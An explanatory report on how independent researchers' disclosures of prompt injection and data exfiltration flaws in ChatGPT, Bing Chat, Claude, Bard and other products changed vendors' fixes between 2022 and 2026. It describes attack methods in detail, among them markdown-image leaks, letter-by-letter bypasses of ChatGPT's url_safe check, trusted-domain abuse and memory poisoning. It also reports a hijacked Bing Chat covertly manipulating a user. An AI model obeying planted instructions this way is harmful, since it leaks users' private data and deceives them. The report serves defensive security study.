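# How independent researchers shaped the security practices of AI companies

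## What prompt injection and data exfiltration are, and how flaws are reported

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It became a practical security problem when companies built products on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, and gave those products access to email, files and the web. An attacker who can get such a product to read a few sentences can sometimes make it leak its user's data. Since 2022, people outside the companies have found and reported many of these flaws, then tested the fixes. The question is whether their work changed how the companies build and run their products, or only sped up fixes that would have come anyway.

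Outsiders worked on prompt injection from the start. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) credits its discovery to a team at the company Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, Simon Willison, an open-source developer, named it "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. In the prompt injection cases relevant to this report, the user is the victim.

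*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, email or file. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account. The paper showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the chat sidebar beside that page.

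### Why a model follows instructions in a document

Suppose a developer writes a program that summarises email. The program joins the developer's instruction to the email and sends both to the model as one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p the developer's prompt, d the data, and || means "joined to". The model splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. If the email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model uses that sentence in its prediction in the same way as the developer's instruction.

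Products add labels and separators to show where the instructions end. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The labels are themselves part of the model's input. Training can make a model likely to follow them, but no separate mechanism enforces them.

SQL injection resembles prompt injection, but it has a cure. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into the middle of a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command without the text, so it treats the text only as a value. In December 2025, David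 C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, and the tool treats that line as an instruction. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can cause it to misuse, and limiting the damage it can do.

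Could a better model remove the problem? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit. Take any internal representation in the model and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate that any method can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At TV = 0.98 the best possible detector still errs 1% of the time, and an attacker will go looking for that 1%. Overlap is certain at the model's input, since the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context could help to tell the two apart, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not derive it. That is the step a sceptic would press.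 Their theorem also leaves out designs that enforce separation from outside, such as a conventional program that decides which of the model's requested actions may run.

Changing the model's input format helps somewhat against prompt injection. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, trained small research models to receive the developer's instructions and the user's input in parallel streams. On one test of indirect injection, the attacks' success rate fell from 76% to 42% for one model and from 81% to 42% for another, without any training against attacks. On Gandalf, a test in which the attacker can keep trying to extract a single secret, about 96% of attacks still worked. Results from such small models don't show how often attacks succeed against commercial products, but they suggest that the model only partly separates instructions from input. *Prompt Injection Remains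 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026.

### The three conditions for a leak

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, pointed out that an attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted text, and can send information out.

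In this invented example, an attacker uses prompt injection to exfiltrate data. Mara, an accountant, uses an assistant that can read her mailbox and open web pages. A stranger sends her an email with instructions for the assistant hidden in white text on a white background. The instructions are to find a client's bank details and then open a page on the stranger's website, with the details added to the end of the address. When Mara asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, looks up the details and requests the page. The stranger's server records every address requested from it, so the stranger now has the bank details, while Mara sees an ordinary summary.

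The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing. If the assistant can open the stranger's email but nothing else in the mailbox, it has no bank details to send. If it reads only documents that Mara wrote herself, it never encounters the hidden text. If it cannot contact outside addresses, the injection may still work, in that the assistant follows the planted instruction and finds the bank details, but it cannot send them out.

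Companies have mostly chosen to block the exfiltration channel, the product feature that carries the data out, such as image loading, links or an allowed web address. The alternative is to restrict what the assistant can read, but an email assistant that cannot read email from strangers, or cannot see the mailbox, is of little use. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, and noted that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel. Finding every channel is difficult. Anthropic's Claude Cowork by default lets traffic out only to a short list of domains, but the security firm PromptArmor got files out through Anthropic's own API domain, which was on the list (Willison, 2026).

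The three conditions apply to data theft and are not a general test of safety. Fogel warned that researchers have made attacks work with only two of them present. Rehberger planted text in a Google document that made the built-in AI produce a scam message urging the reader to phone a number, an attack that needs neither private data nor a channel for sending it out.

Vendors can repair these flaws in two ways. A point fix stops the reported attack and little else. Mara's vendor might filter out emails that contain the stranger's wording, but the stranger would reword them. David C warns against such filters because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. A class-level fix closes an exfiltration channel whatever the injected text says. In Mara's case, the vendor would stop the assistant from opening any address outside a vetted list. Microsoft advises developers to expect some injections to succeed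 when they design their systems, and to combine defences that work most of the time with ones that work by fixed rule. A class-level fix works by fixed rule, but it covers only the channel it closes and, as the Cowork case showed, depends on what the vendor puts on the list.

### The life of a report

Most researchers who find such a flaw practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the company first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which sets out how companies should handle the process. The guidance is for software makers in general, and real cases often depart from it.

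To find the flaw, a careful researcher would test Mara's assistant with their own account and fake bank details, and stop once the details arrived, since CISA advises companies to limit testing to the minimum that confirms a flaw. The researcher then sends a private report with the steps to reproduce the attack. At this point the researcher's protection is safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over research done within stated rules. CISA's sample wording covers the legal part of this promise. Under it, the company treats good-faith research as authorised and will say so if a third party sues.

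CISA suggests that the company acknowledge the report within two or three business days. Staff then triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, how much harm it could do, and whether it is in scope, meaning that the company's reporting rules cover that product and type of flaw. OpenAI's safety programme, for example, accepts reports of third-party injection that leaks a user's data only if the attack works at least half the time. Google listed data theft through injection in its coding tool Antigravity as a known issue, which made new reports of it ineligible for payment (Willison, 2025).

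Staff also give the flaw a severity score, commonly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easily. Prompt injection is hard to score this way because the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The score still helps determine how soon engineers start on a fix. CISA recommends that the company let the researcher check the fix and have its developers look for other flaws of the same class.

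Companies that pay for reports do so through a bug bounty, a programme that rewards reports of flaws that fall within published rules. The company may also assign a CVE, a public identifier that lets users and defenders track a single vulnerability, and publish an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw, the versions it affected and what to do. CISA also wants CVEs for flaws found by a company's own staff, and it discourages silent fixes, which are repairs the company never mentions. Silent fixes are especially easy with AI products that run on the company's servers, because users have nothing to install and a repair may leave no public trace unless the company or the researcher writes about it.

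Publication is usually the last step. The timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, lists several earlier steps under January 2025. The security team Aim Labs found the attack, got it past Microsoft's injection detector and link filter, found an allowed Microsoft address that could carry the data out, and reported it all privately to Microsoft. Researchers sometimes publish before a flaw is fixed. In August 2025 Rehberger released a report a day on flaws in AI tools, and Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had left "an alarming number" of them unfixed after 90 or 120 days.

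### Who the outside researchers are

An outside researcher is someone who tests a product without being employed or contracted by its maker. The term covers individuals, academics and security firms, whose incentives differ.

Individuals such as Rehberger can earn bounties, public credit and invitations to speak. They are also free to return to the same product year after year, which few employers would pay for. Academics need publishable results, and a general finding serves them better than one repaired product. Greshake and colleagues offered a taxonomy of threats and put their demonstrations online for others to build on. Security firms attract customers by finding flaws in famous products. Firms and other teams now publish at a fast pace. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams breaking AI agents in about ten days that July. One of them, the firm Manifold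 Security, found that any browser extension could set off built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. A company that sells protection gains when a flaw sounds grave, so its own severity rating is worth checking.

The groups overlap. Two of the six people behind the 2023 work on indirect injection had ties to a security company, sequire technology. Some testers are commercial rivals of the companies whose products they test. Brave, which makes a web browser, has publicly reported injection flaws in Comet, a competing AI browser. Some people who find flaws never report them, so the public record undercounts the flaws outsiders know about. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* warns maintainers of incentives to keep quiet, "sometimes including cash".

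### How to tell influence from coincidence

Suppose Mara's vendor receives a report in March and ships a fix in April. The report probably determined when the fix shipped, but the timing is weak evidence that the report had any further influence. Almost any company will patch a flaw that an outsider is about to publish, and the vendor's own staff may already have been working on a fix.

A changed written rule, such as a bounty programme starting to accept a kind of flaw it used to turn away, is stronger evidence because it governs reports that nobody has sent yet. A class-level fix counts for more than a point fix because it protects against attacks that the original researcher never tried. Another sign is carry-over, when a company's later product ships with the safeguard that an earlier report prompted. If Mara's vendor launches a phone app with the vetted address list on its first day,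 someone turned one report into a standing requirement. If the app leaks in the old way, only the team that wrote the original patch learned from the report.

Even these signs can have other causes. The most obvious is the work of internal security teams. Microsoft (2025) described several layers of defence against indirect injection, including "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". That is a class-level fix, but the description doesn't specify who found the "known" methods. Customers can also press for changes, and a bank that buys an assistant for thousands of employees may get them through a private contract. Competitors can embarrass a company into acting, as Brave tried to do. Regulators can require changes too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges suppliers to maintain a disclosure policy, so a new policy may not be a response to researchers.

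Real attacks are the remaining rival explanation for companies' security practices, and the evidence for them is recent. In August 2026, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In December, Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts as an anti-abuse measure.

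Dates can sometimes rule out some of these explanations. Criminal tools reported in 2026 cannot explain a fix made in 2023, and an EU law adopted in October 2024 is unlikely to explain it. It is much harder to rule out that an internal team prompted the fix, because outsiders can see little of that team's work. The best evidence against that explanation is a company statement crediting a researcher's report, or a change that matches an unusual detail of the researcher's findings.

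## One image leak reported to four companies, 2022 to 2023

In 2023 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported nearly the same flaw to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Planted instructions could make each company's chatbot leak a conversation through an image. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google fixed it within about ten weeks of each report. OpenAI declined to fix it, but added a first safeguard eight months later. Because the same person reported nearly the same flaw to each company, their responses can be compared. All four had some warning, because outside researchers had been describing prompt injection since 2022.

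### The first reports of prompt injection

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, emailed OpenAI about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI then sold to developers. Preamble's staff had asked GPT-3 to label sentences true or false, and found that an instruction placed among the sentences could dictate the label. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. Preamble mentions no change that OpenAI made as a result. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that the flaw was still there months later because GPT-3 had no quick fix.

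The flaw did little harm at the time because GPT-3 had no memory, tools or internet connection. An injection could produce a wrong label or forbidden text, but not much else. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh recalls that the company kept its method private because the attack was so simple and effective. Preamble also filed for patents on a defence that would mark each token as trusted or untrusted. The company sells AI security and gains from being remembered as first, but it published its email to OpenAI, and *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same month for the first report.

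Four months later, on 11 September 2022, the attack became public anyway when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Rehberger describes Goodside's work as parallel to Preamble's. In one example, a developer's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to output a taunt instead, and it did. The attack still worked after Goodside added a warning to the developer's prompt that the text might contain tricks.

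The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem and explained that it mattered for security because developers were already selling software that pasted strangers' text into prompts. Willison hoped OpenAI would offer an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and still followed instructions in the data.

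Within days of Goodside's post, Twitter users were hijacking a recruitment startup's GPT-3 bot, in one case getting it to threaten the US president. Preamble released its report on 22 September. Jon Cefalu, who discovered the attack at Preamble, explained in a comment on Schneier's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022) that it did so because the issue was in the news and people were now using the attack. Preamble had told the one company that might have fixed GPT-3, but the developers building on it heard nothing for four months, until Goodside and Willison reached them.

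Greshake and colleagues followed in early 2023 with their work on indirect prompt injection. According to Koltermann (2023), *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered*, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the company sequire technology took the idea to researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, in mid-February, and the group wrote up its first experiments within a week. The experiments used mock applications with invented emails and search results. In its conference slides, *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the group said the attacks had been speculative when the first version of the paper came out. When the same attacks worked on Bing Chat, the group informed OpenAI, Microsoft and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

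In one test of Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues hid text on a web page that told the chatbot to learn the user's real name and to persuade the user "without raising suspicion". A team member posed as a journalist. Bing Chat asked what topics the journalist covered and whether they used a pen name, then offered a link with the name built into the address. The theft worked only if the user clicked the link, but the hidden text had given only the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. The team also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but obeyed such a prompt when it was in a web page. Microsoft appeared to be filtering what users typed but not the web pages. The team did not measure how often its attacks succeeded. Its attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was much less effective inside larger programs.

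Microsoft's first visible response was narrow. Willison had publicised the demonstration in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* by 1 March 2023. Greshake noted in *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* that Microsoft was preventing Bing Chat from reading sites on GitHub Pages, the free hosting service that Greshake's demonstration page used. If this was a response to the demonstration, it still left attackers free to use any other host. In August, Koltermann wrote that the vendors had not fully fixed the flaws.

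The paper had a clearer effect on the BSI, which in July advised companies to assess the risk of indirect injection explicitly and to have a person authorise critical actions. Koltermann, writing for CISPA, says the paper also led to an earlier BSI position paper, though CISPA may have reason to overstate its own influence. Google also adopted the term indirect injection, and its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Greshake with coining it and describes automated tests that Google runs on its own systems.

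### How an image carries data out

Chatbots format their answers in markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, links and images. The markdown for an image includes a web address. The chat page turns the markdown into a web image, and the browser fetches the file from that address as soon as the answer appears.

In the earlier example, Mara's assistant leaked a client's bank details by opening a page on a stranger's website. Suppose the vendor removes its ability to open web pages. The stranger can still get the details through an image:

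1. The stranger's email tells the assistant to include an image from the stranger's server in its answer, and to add the bank details to the end of the image's address.
2. Mara asks for a summary of her mail. The assistant reads the email and writes the summary, followed by the image notation with the details inside the address.
3. The chat page converts the notation into an image.
4. Mara's browser requests the image from the stranger's server, and the request contains the full address.
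5. The server records the address. It sends back a transparent image one pixel wide, so Mara notices nothing.

Mara's browser connects to the stranger without her clicking on anything or the assistant making contact itself. Any chatbot that shows images from arbitrary addresses can therefore leak data, even if its developers gave it no web access.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the image leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an injection that arrives through the clipboard: a website secretly adds instructions to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. Samoilenko could easily extract a user's earlier prompts or code, but found passwords and access keys very difficult to get, and the same injection sometimes failed. The attack, Samoilenko wrote, "doesn't take advantage of any vulnerabilities".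 The chat page and the browser work as designed, and the harm comes from combining them with a model that follows planted instructions. Samoilenko nevertheless urged OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from showing the images used in the leak.

Rehberger found the same leak independently a few days later, according to the post *ChatGPT Plugins*. A flaw that two people find within days of each other is probably not hard to find, so OpenAI's own staff or a criminal could have found it too.

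### Seven reports from one researcher

Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI on 9 April, then found it in other products over the rest of the year. The dates below come from Rehberger's blog. Each period ends on the date the company closed the report or Rehberger learned of the fix, so some fixes may have come earlier.

| Product | Reported (2023) | Company's response | Fix | Time taken |
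|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Bing Chat | 8 April | Acknowledged the flaw and began a fix | Allowed list of image hosts | 68 days |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | 9 April | "Won't fix" | Server check of image addresses, from December | About 8 months |
| Anthropic Claude | 12 July | Validated the report on 18 July | User must click to show an image | 14 days |
| Microsoft Azure AI Playground | 24 July | Was developing a fix on 1 September | Image notation altered so that it no longer works | 51 days |
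| Google Cloud Vertex AI | 30 August | Accepted the report in 22 minutes; paid a reward | Images and links no longer displayed | 50 days at most |
| Google Bard | 19 September | Confirmed the fix when asked | Apparently a filter on image addresses | 30 days at most |
| Google Colab | 29 November | Confirmed the flaw; paid no reward | Image leak closed, method not stated | 5 to 9 weeks |

Rehberger warned OpenAI that plugins, which connected ChatGPT to websites and other services, would let attackers use the leak remotely. OpenAI answered that displaying markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

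In September Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft describing a more powerful version of the attack. A long conversation is hard to fit in a web address, so the injected text first instructed ChatGPT to record the conversation using whatever plugin the user had enabled. Plugins produced documents, diagrams and a narrated video with the stolen text in its subtitles. ChatGPT then leaked only the address of the finished file through an image. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI sent only an automated reply.

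### What the companies changed

Google made the most thorough repair, in the part of Vertex AI where developers try out models. As far as Rehberger could tell, Google stopped displaying images and links there altogether. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* calls this probably the best possible fix for a tool that doesn't need images. Willison noted that Amazon later stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from outputting links.

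Bing Chat needed to display images because users could ask it to create them. Microsoft introduced a Content Security Policy, a rule that limits where the browser may load a site's content from. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a version that allowed images only from four Bing addresses. This fix targets the class of leak rather than a single instance, and outsiders can check it by reading the policy in their own browsers.

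An allowed list has to be short, though, and the one for Google's chatbot, Bard, accepted any address ending in google.com. The policy was already in place when Rehberger, Greshake and Joseph Thacker examined Bard. Google also lets its users run small programs, called Apps Scripts, at google.com addresses. Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received to a Google document, so an injection could make Bard leak a user's conversation to an address on the list. Google had recently let Bard read users' email and documents, so an attacker could deliver the injection by sharing a file with the victim. Google left the list unchanged when it fixed the flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, images still loaded, and Google seemed to have added a filter against putting data into their addresses.

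Anthropic's fix added a "Show Image" button to Claude, and the browser requests nothing until the user clicks it. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* judges this imperfect, but it stopped data from being stolen automatically. An attacker would now have to persuade the user to click, and Greshake and colleagues had already shown that a hijacked chatbot readily tries to persuade users.

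Microsoft used a different method for its second repair, in Azure AI Playground, a tool for trying out models. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes how the company inserted a space into the image notation so that the page no longer recognised the notation. Rehberger reported the flaw 39 days after Microsoft had told him about the Bing fix, so Microsoft had not yet applied the lesson from Bing to the Azure product.

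Google did no better at carrying fixes from one product to another. In late November, weeks after Google had confirmed the Bard and Vertex AI fixes, Rehberger found the leak in the AI assistant in Colab, Google's online notebook for writing and running code. Rehberger's 2024 list of products with this leak has eleven entries, five from Google and three from Microsoft. Some of those products may have had the flaw at the same time, so the count doesn't measure how often a company repeated a mistake it had already corrected. It does suggest that product teams at both companies mostly learned of the problem from reports about their own products. The security firm PromptArmor later found the leak in OpenAI's log viewer for developers too.

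### Why OpenAI took so much longer

Microsoft and Google had long-established teams for handling security reports, and the 22-minute acceptance fits that experience. But Anthropic, a much younger company, finished soonest. OpenAI was also responding to reports. It had confirmed Preamble's within half an hour, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* mentions lengthy discussions in April 2023. OpenAI read the image leak report too, but decided against a fix.

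Product design explains more, at least about which fix each company chose. Bing Chat's images came from Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could use a short list with little disruption. ChatGPT's plugins returned material from many outside companies, and a short list would probably have broken some of them. That gave OpenAI a reason not to copy Microsoft, but not a good reason to leave the leak open, because a button like Claude's works with images from any address. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* argues that a fix in April would have been simple and taken little work, though Rehberger could not see OpenAI's code or what else its engineers had to do.

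OpenAI may also have thought the danger small because Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT needed the user to paste in the poisoned text, whereas Bing Chat in April 2023 could read whatever page the user had open. But the Azure and Vertex AI leaks also depended on pasting. Rehberger rated both as medium severity, and Microsoft and Google fixed them. On 19 May Willison (2023) publicised a demonstration in which Rehberger had ChatGPT visit a web page whose hidden instructions made it fetch the user's latest email through one plugin and send it out through another. This was public evidence that an attacker could inject instructions into ChatGPT remotely, but OpenAI left the image leak open for another seven months.

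Public pressure is the hardest explanation to judge. The ChatGPT leak was the most publicised of the seven, and it took the longest to fix. Willison (2023) had drawn attention to it by 14 April, while Rehberger's accounts of the leaks in the other products describe fixes already in place. Researchers tend to go public when a company refuses to act, so this pattern doesn't show that publicity slows companies down.

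The timing in December seems to fit better with public pressure having led OpenAI to act. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that on 12 December Rehberger published an attack using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user can configure. The custom GPT, named "The Thief", asked people for their email address and password and sent them to an outside server. By 21 December Willison (2023) was reporting OpenAI's first safeguard. But OpenAI had not added one during eight months of earlier publicity, and it had introduced custom GPTs only in November. Any paying user could now build a ChatGPT that stole passwords, so OpenAI had a reason to act whether or not Rehberger wrote about it.

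The simplest explanation that fits all seven cases is that companies fixed the leak once they classed it as a security flaw. Whenever staff accepted the report, the company fixed the leak within ten weeks. However, this explanation comes close to restating the outcome, because OpenAI's reasons for calling image display a feature are not public. Classification was also inconsistent within companies. Google paid for the Vertex AI report but not the Colab one, and Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* complains that Google handled similar findings differently.

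### What seven cases can establish

Because Rehberger reported the same flaw to all four companies, differences in researchers' skill or reputation cannot explain why one company acted and another refused. Timing may have mattered, though, because by July Anthropic's staff could have read about Microsoft's fix, which would have made the report easier to believe and the remedy easier to choose. The fairest comparison is between Microsoft and OpenAI, which received their reports a day apart, but Bing Chat was more exposed than ChatGPT that week. The table also omits any company that had handled the problem better by blocking outside images before launch, since Rehberger would have had nothing to report to it.

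The cases suggest that the companies closed the leak sooner because of outsiders. OpenAI knew about the leak for eight months and left users exposed, so a company's own knowledge of the problem was not enough to get it fixed.

Colab is even better evidence, because Google's staff had already seen the danger there. When Rehberger extracted the assistant's built-in instructions, they told the model not to display images, evidently to prevent this kind of leak. Rehberger got past the instruction by having the model assemble the image notation from fragments, and Google closed the leak after he reported it. The danger was low at that point, since a user had to paste in the malicious text. Rehberger reported it early because he expected Google to eventually feed the contents of users' notebooks to the model, which it did in 2024. A stranger's notebook could then inject instructions into the assistant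 and offer the user a link that leaked data when clicked, but it could no longer steal data through an image.

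## Three years of retests of ChatGPT's link check

In December 2023 OpenAI began checking the addresses of images before ChatGPT displayed them. This was its first safeguard against the image leak that Rehberger had reported in April and OpenAI had declined to fix. Researchers call the check url_safe, after the web service that performs it. They have kept testing it and its successors, and found ways to get data out of ChatGPT every year from 2023 to 2026. OpenAI's repairs became more general over that time. But the company also launched new products without a safeguard it already had, and took two years to act against a trick that Rehberger had published when the check first appeared.

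### How the first check worked

When an answer contained an image, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's URL to OpenAI's servers before loading anything. If the servers classified the URL as unsafe, the page left the image out, so the browser never contacted the attacker. Rehberger tried a URL on his own website with an email address added to the end, and the check rejected it.

Microsoft had protected Bing Chat with a list of allowed hosts that anyone could read in a browser. OpenAI kept its criteria on its own servers, so outsiders could only submit addresses and record the results. Rehberger guessed that the check might look up addresses in Bing's search index.

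The iPhone app had no such check that week and still loaded any image. The code that requested the check was part of the web page, so OpenAI had to add it separately to every other app. Embrace The Red suggests OpenAI may have chosen this arrangement to display answers faster, and recommends checking on the server instead, where one change would protect every app. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and predicted that attackers would get past it by hiding data in subdomains or filenames.

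Rehberger had already started on that the morning he noticed the check, when he tried 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d", and he could see no reason for the difference. He then leaked the word "hi" by having ChatGPT load the image for "h" and then the image for "i".

### Why partial blocking slows a leak without ending it

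The attacker in this trick learns from which address the browser requests, not from the content of the address. If the attacker has N usable addresses, each request carries log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Nine addresses give about 3.2 bits per request.

A random 20-character password of lower-case letters and digits contains 20 × log₂ 36, or about 103.4 bits, because each character has 36 possible values. Dividing by about 3.17 bits per request gives 32.6, so the attacker needs at least 33 requests.

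| Addresses the attacker can use | Bits per request | Requests for the password |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 104 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 33 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 11 |
| Any address the model writes | The whole password | 1 |

Blocking three quarters of Rehberger's addresses therefore raised the number of requests an attacker needed from 20 to 33. Restricting the attacker to fixed addresses made a bigger difference, because before the check a single request could carry all the data.

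The figure of 33 requests assumes a perfectly efficient code, which a chatbot would probably get wrong. A simple table would need 40. Nine signals make 81 ordered pairs, so an attacker could assign a different pair to each of the 36 characters. The attack could still fail because browsers keep copies of images they have loaded, so a repeated letter may never reach the attacker's server, and because requests can arrive out of order. Dozens of images might also alert the user, or OpenAI if it watched its logs. Rehberger suggested limiting each answer to one image or a handful.

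Under this report's definitions, url_safe was an incomplete class-level fix. It checked the address, not the wording of the injection, so rephrasing the injection didn't help an attacker. But it only narrowed the image channel in one app and left it fully open in another.

### A new app and a memory that kept leaking

In 2024 OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for macOS without the check, and the existing Android app lacked it too. Rehberger had publicly warned the previous December that each app would need it. OpenAI could have avoided the omission on macOS, because the check was already running on its website.

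The gap became more serious when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, a store of facts and preferences that it consults in every later conversation. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two problems. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to add an image to every answer, with the user's messages in the image's address. After one visit to that page, the macOS app leaked everything the user typed and every reply, in that conversation and all later ones.

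Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. The fix stopped attackers from using images to send data out. Web pages could still write to ChatGPT's memory, so an attacker could keep feeding a user false information. Blocking the images first was sensible, because OpenAI could do that reliably but could not reliably stop injections. But as a fix for the whole class of vulnerability, it came nine months late and only extended the 2023 check to another app.

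The order of events suggests that the demonstration prompted OpenAI to act. The missing check had been public knowledge since December, and OpenAI had turned down the memory report in May. It acted after somebody showed both issues working together on a live product. An internal plan to add the check to every app could also explain the timing, but it would be odd for such a plan to leave out an app that had not yet been released.

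### Trusted domains that strangers could use

Researchers worked out parts of the hidden criteria by trial and error. *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, by the security company Imperva, describes a rule under which ChatGPT loaded an image only if its address had already appeared in the conversation. Such a rule relies on the fact that an existing address can't contain data the model adds later. Imperva found a way around the rule.

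The check also trusted certain domains, but a trusted domain is unsafe if attackers can use it to receive stolen data. Google had the same problem with Bard in 2023. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI. One used windows.net, a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of incoming requests. ChatGPT accepted new addresses there with the user's data attached, so an attacker could again steal whole messages in one request.

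The security company Tenable independently found another bypass and reported it on 10 December 2024. Bing's search results are links on bing.com that forward the visitor to the actual site, and url_safe always accepted bing.com. Any website that Bing had indexed therefore had an approved address. Tenable could not change these links, so it used Rehberger's 2023 trick with a full alphabet, getting one page indexed for each letter and having ChatGPT load the pages in sequence.

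OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report on the day it arrived. Tenable asked for a status update six times between 17 December and 4 March 2025, and its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, lists no fix. The log contains no explanation from OpenAI, which may have neglected the report or been working slowly on a larger replacement.

Rehberger waited longer to publish the windows.net bypass. He released it in August 2025, with part of the attack withheld, after asking OpenAI about it several times over the previous month and getting no answer. By then ChatGPT also kept summaries of recent conversations, and an instruction planted in a web page or PDF could make it send them to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* recommends that OpenAI publish the list of trusted domains and let business customers edit it.

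Around the same month, OpenAI tightened the check and stopped these attacks, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Before publishing his post, Rehberger had noticed that the check no longer showed up in the browser's traffic, and he took this as a sign that OpenAI was already changing it. The private reports of 2024 could have started that work. His post came too late to start it but may have sped it up.

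Tenable's fuller account, *HackedGPT* (2025), followed in November with seven findings. The most interesting was a way around a defence OpenAI had built into browsing. ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, instead of reading them itself. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so an injection there could not expose them. Tenable planted a blog comment that made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed those instructions. A display bug hid them from the user, and Bing links carried the data out.

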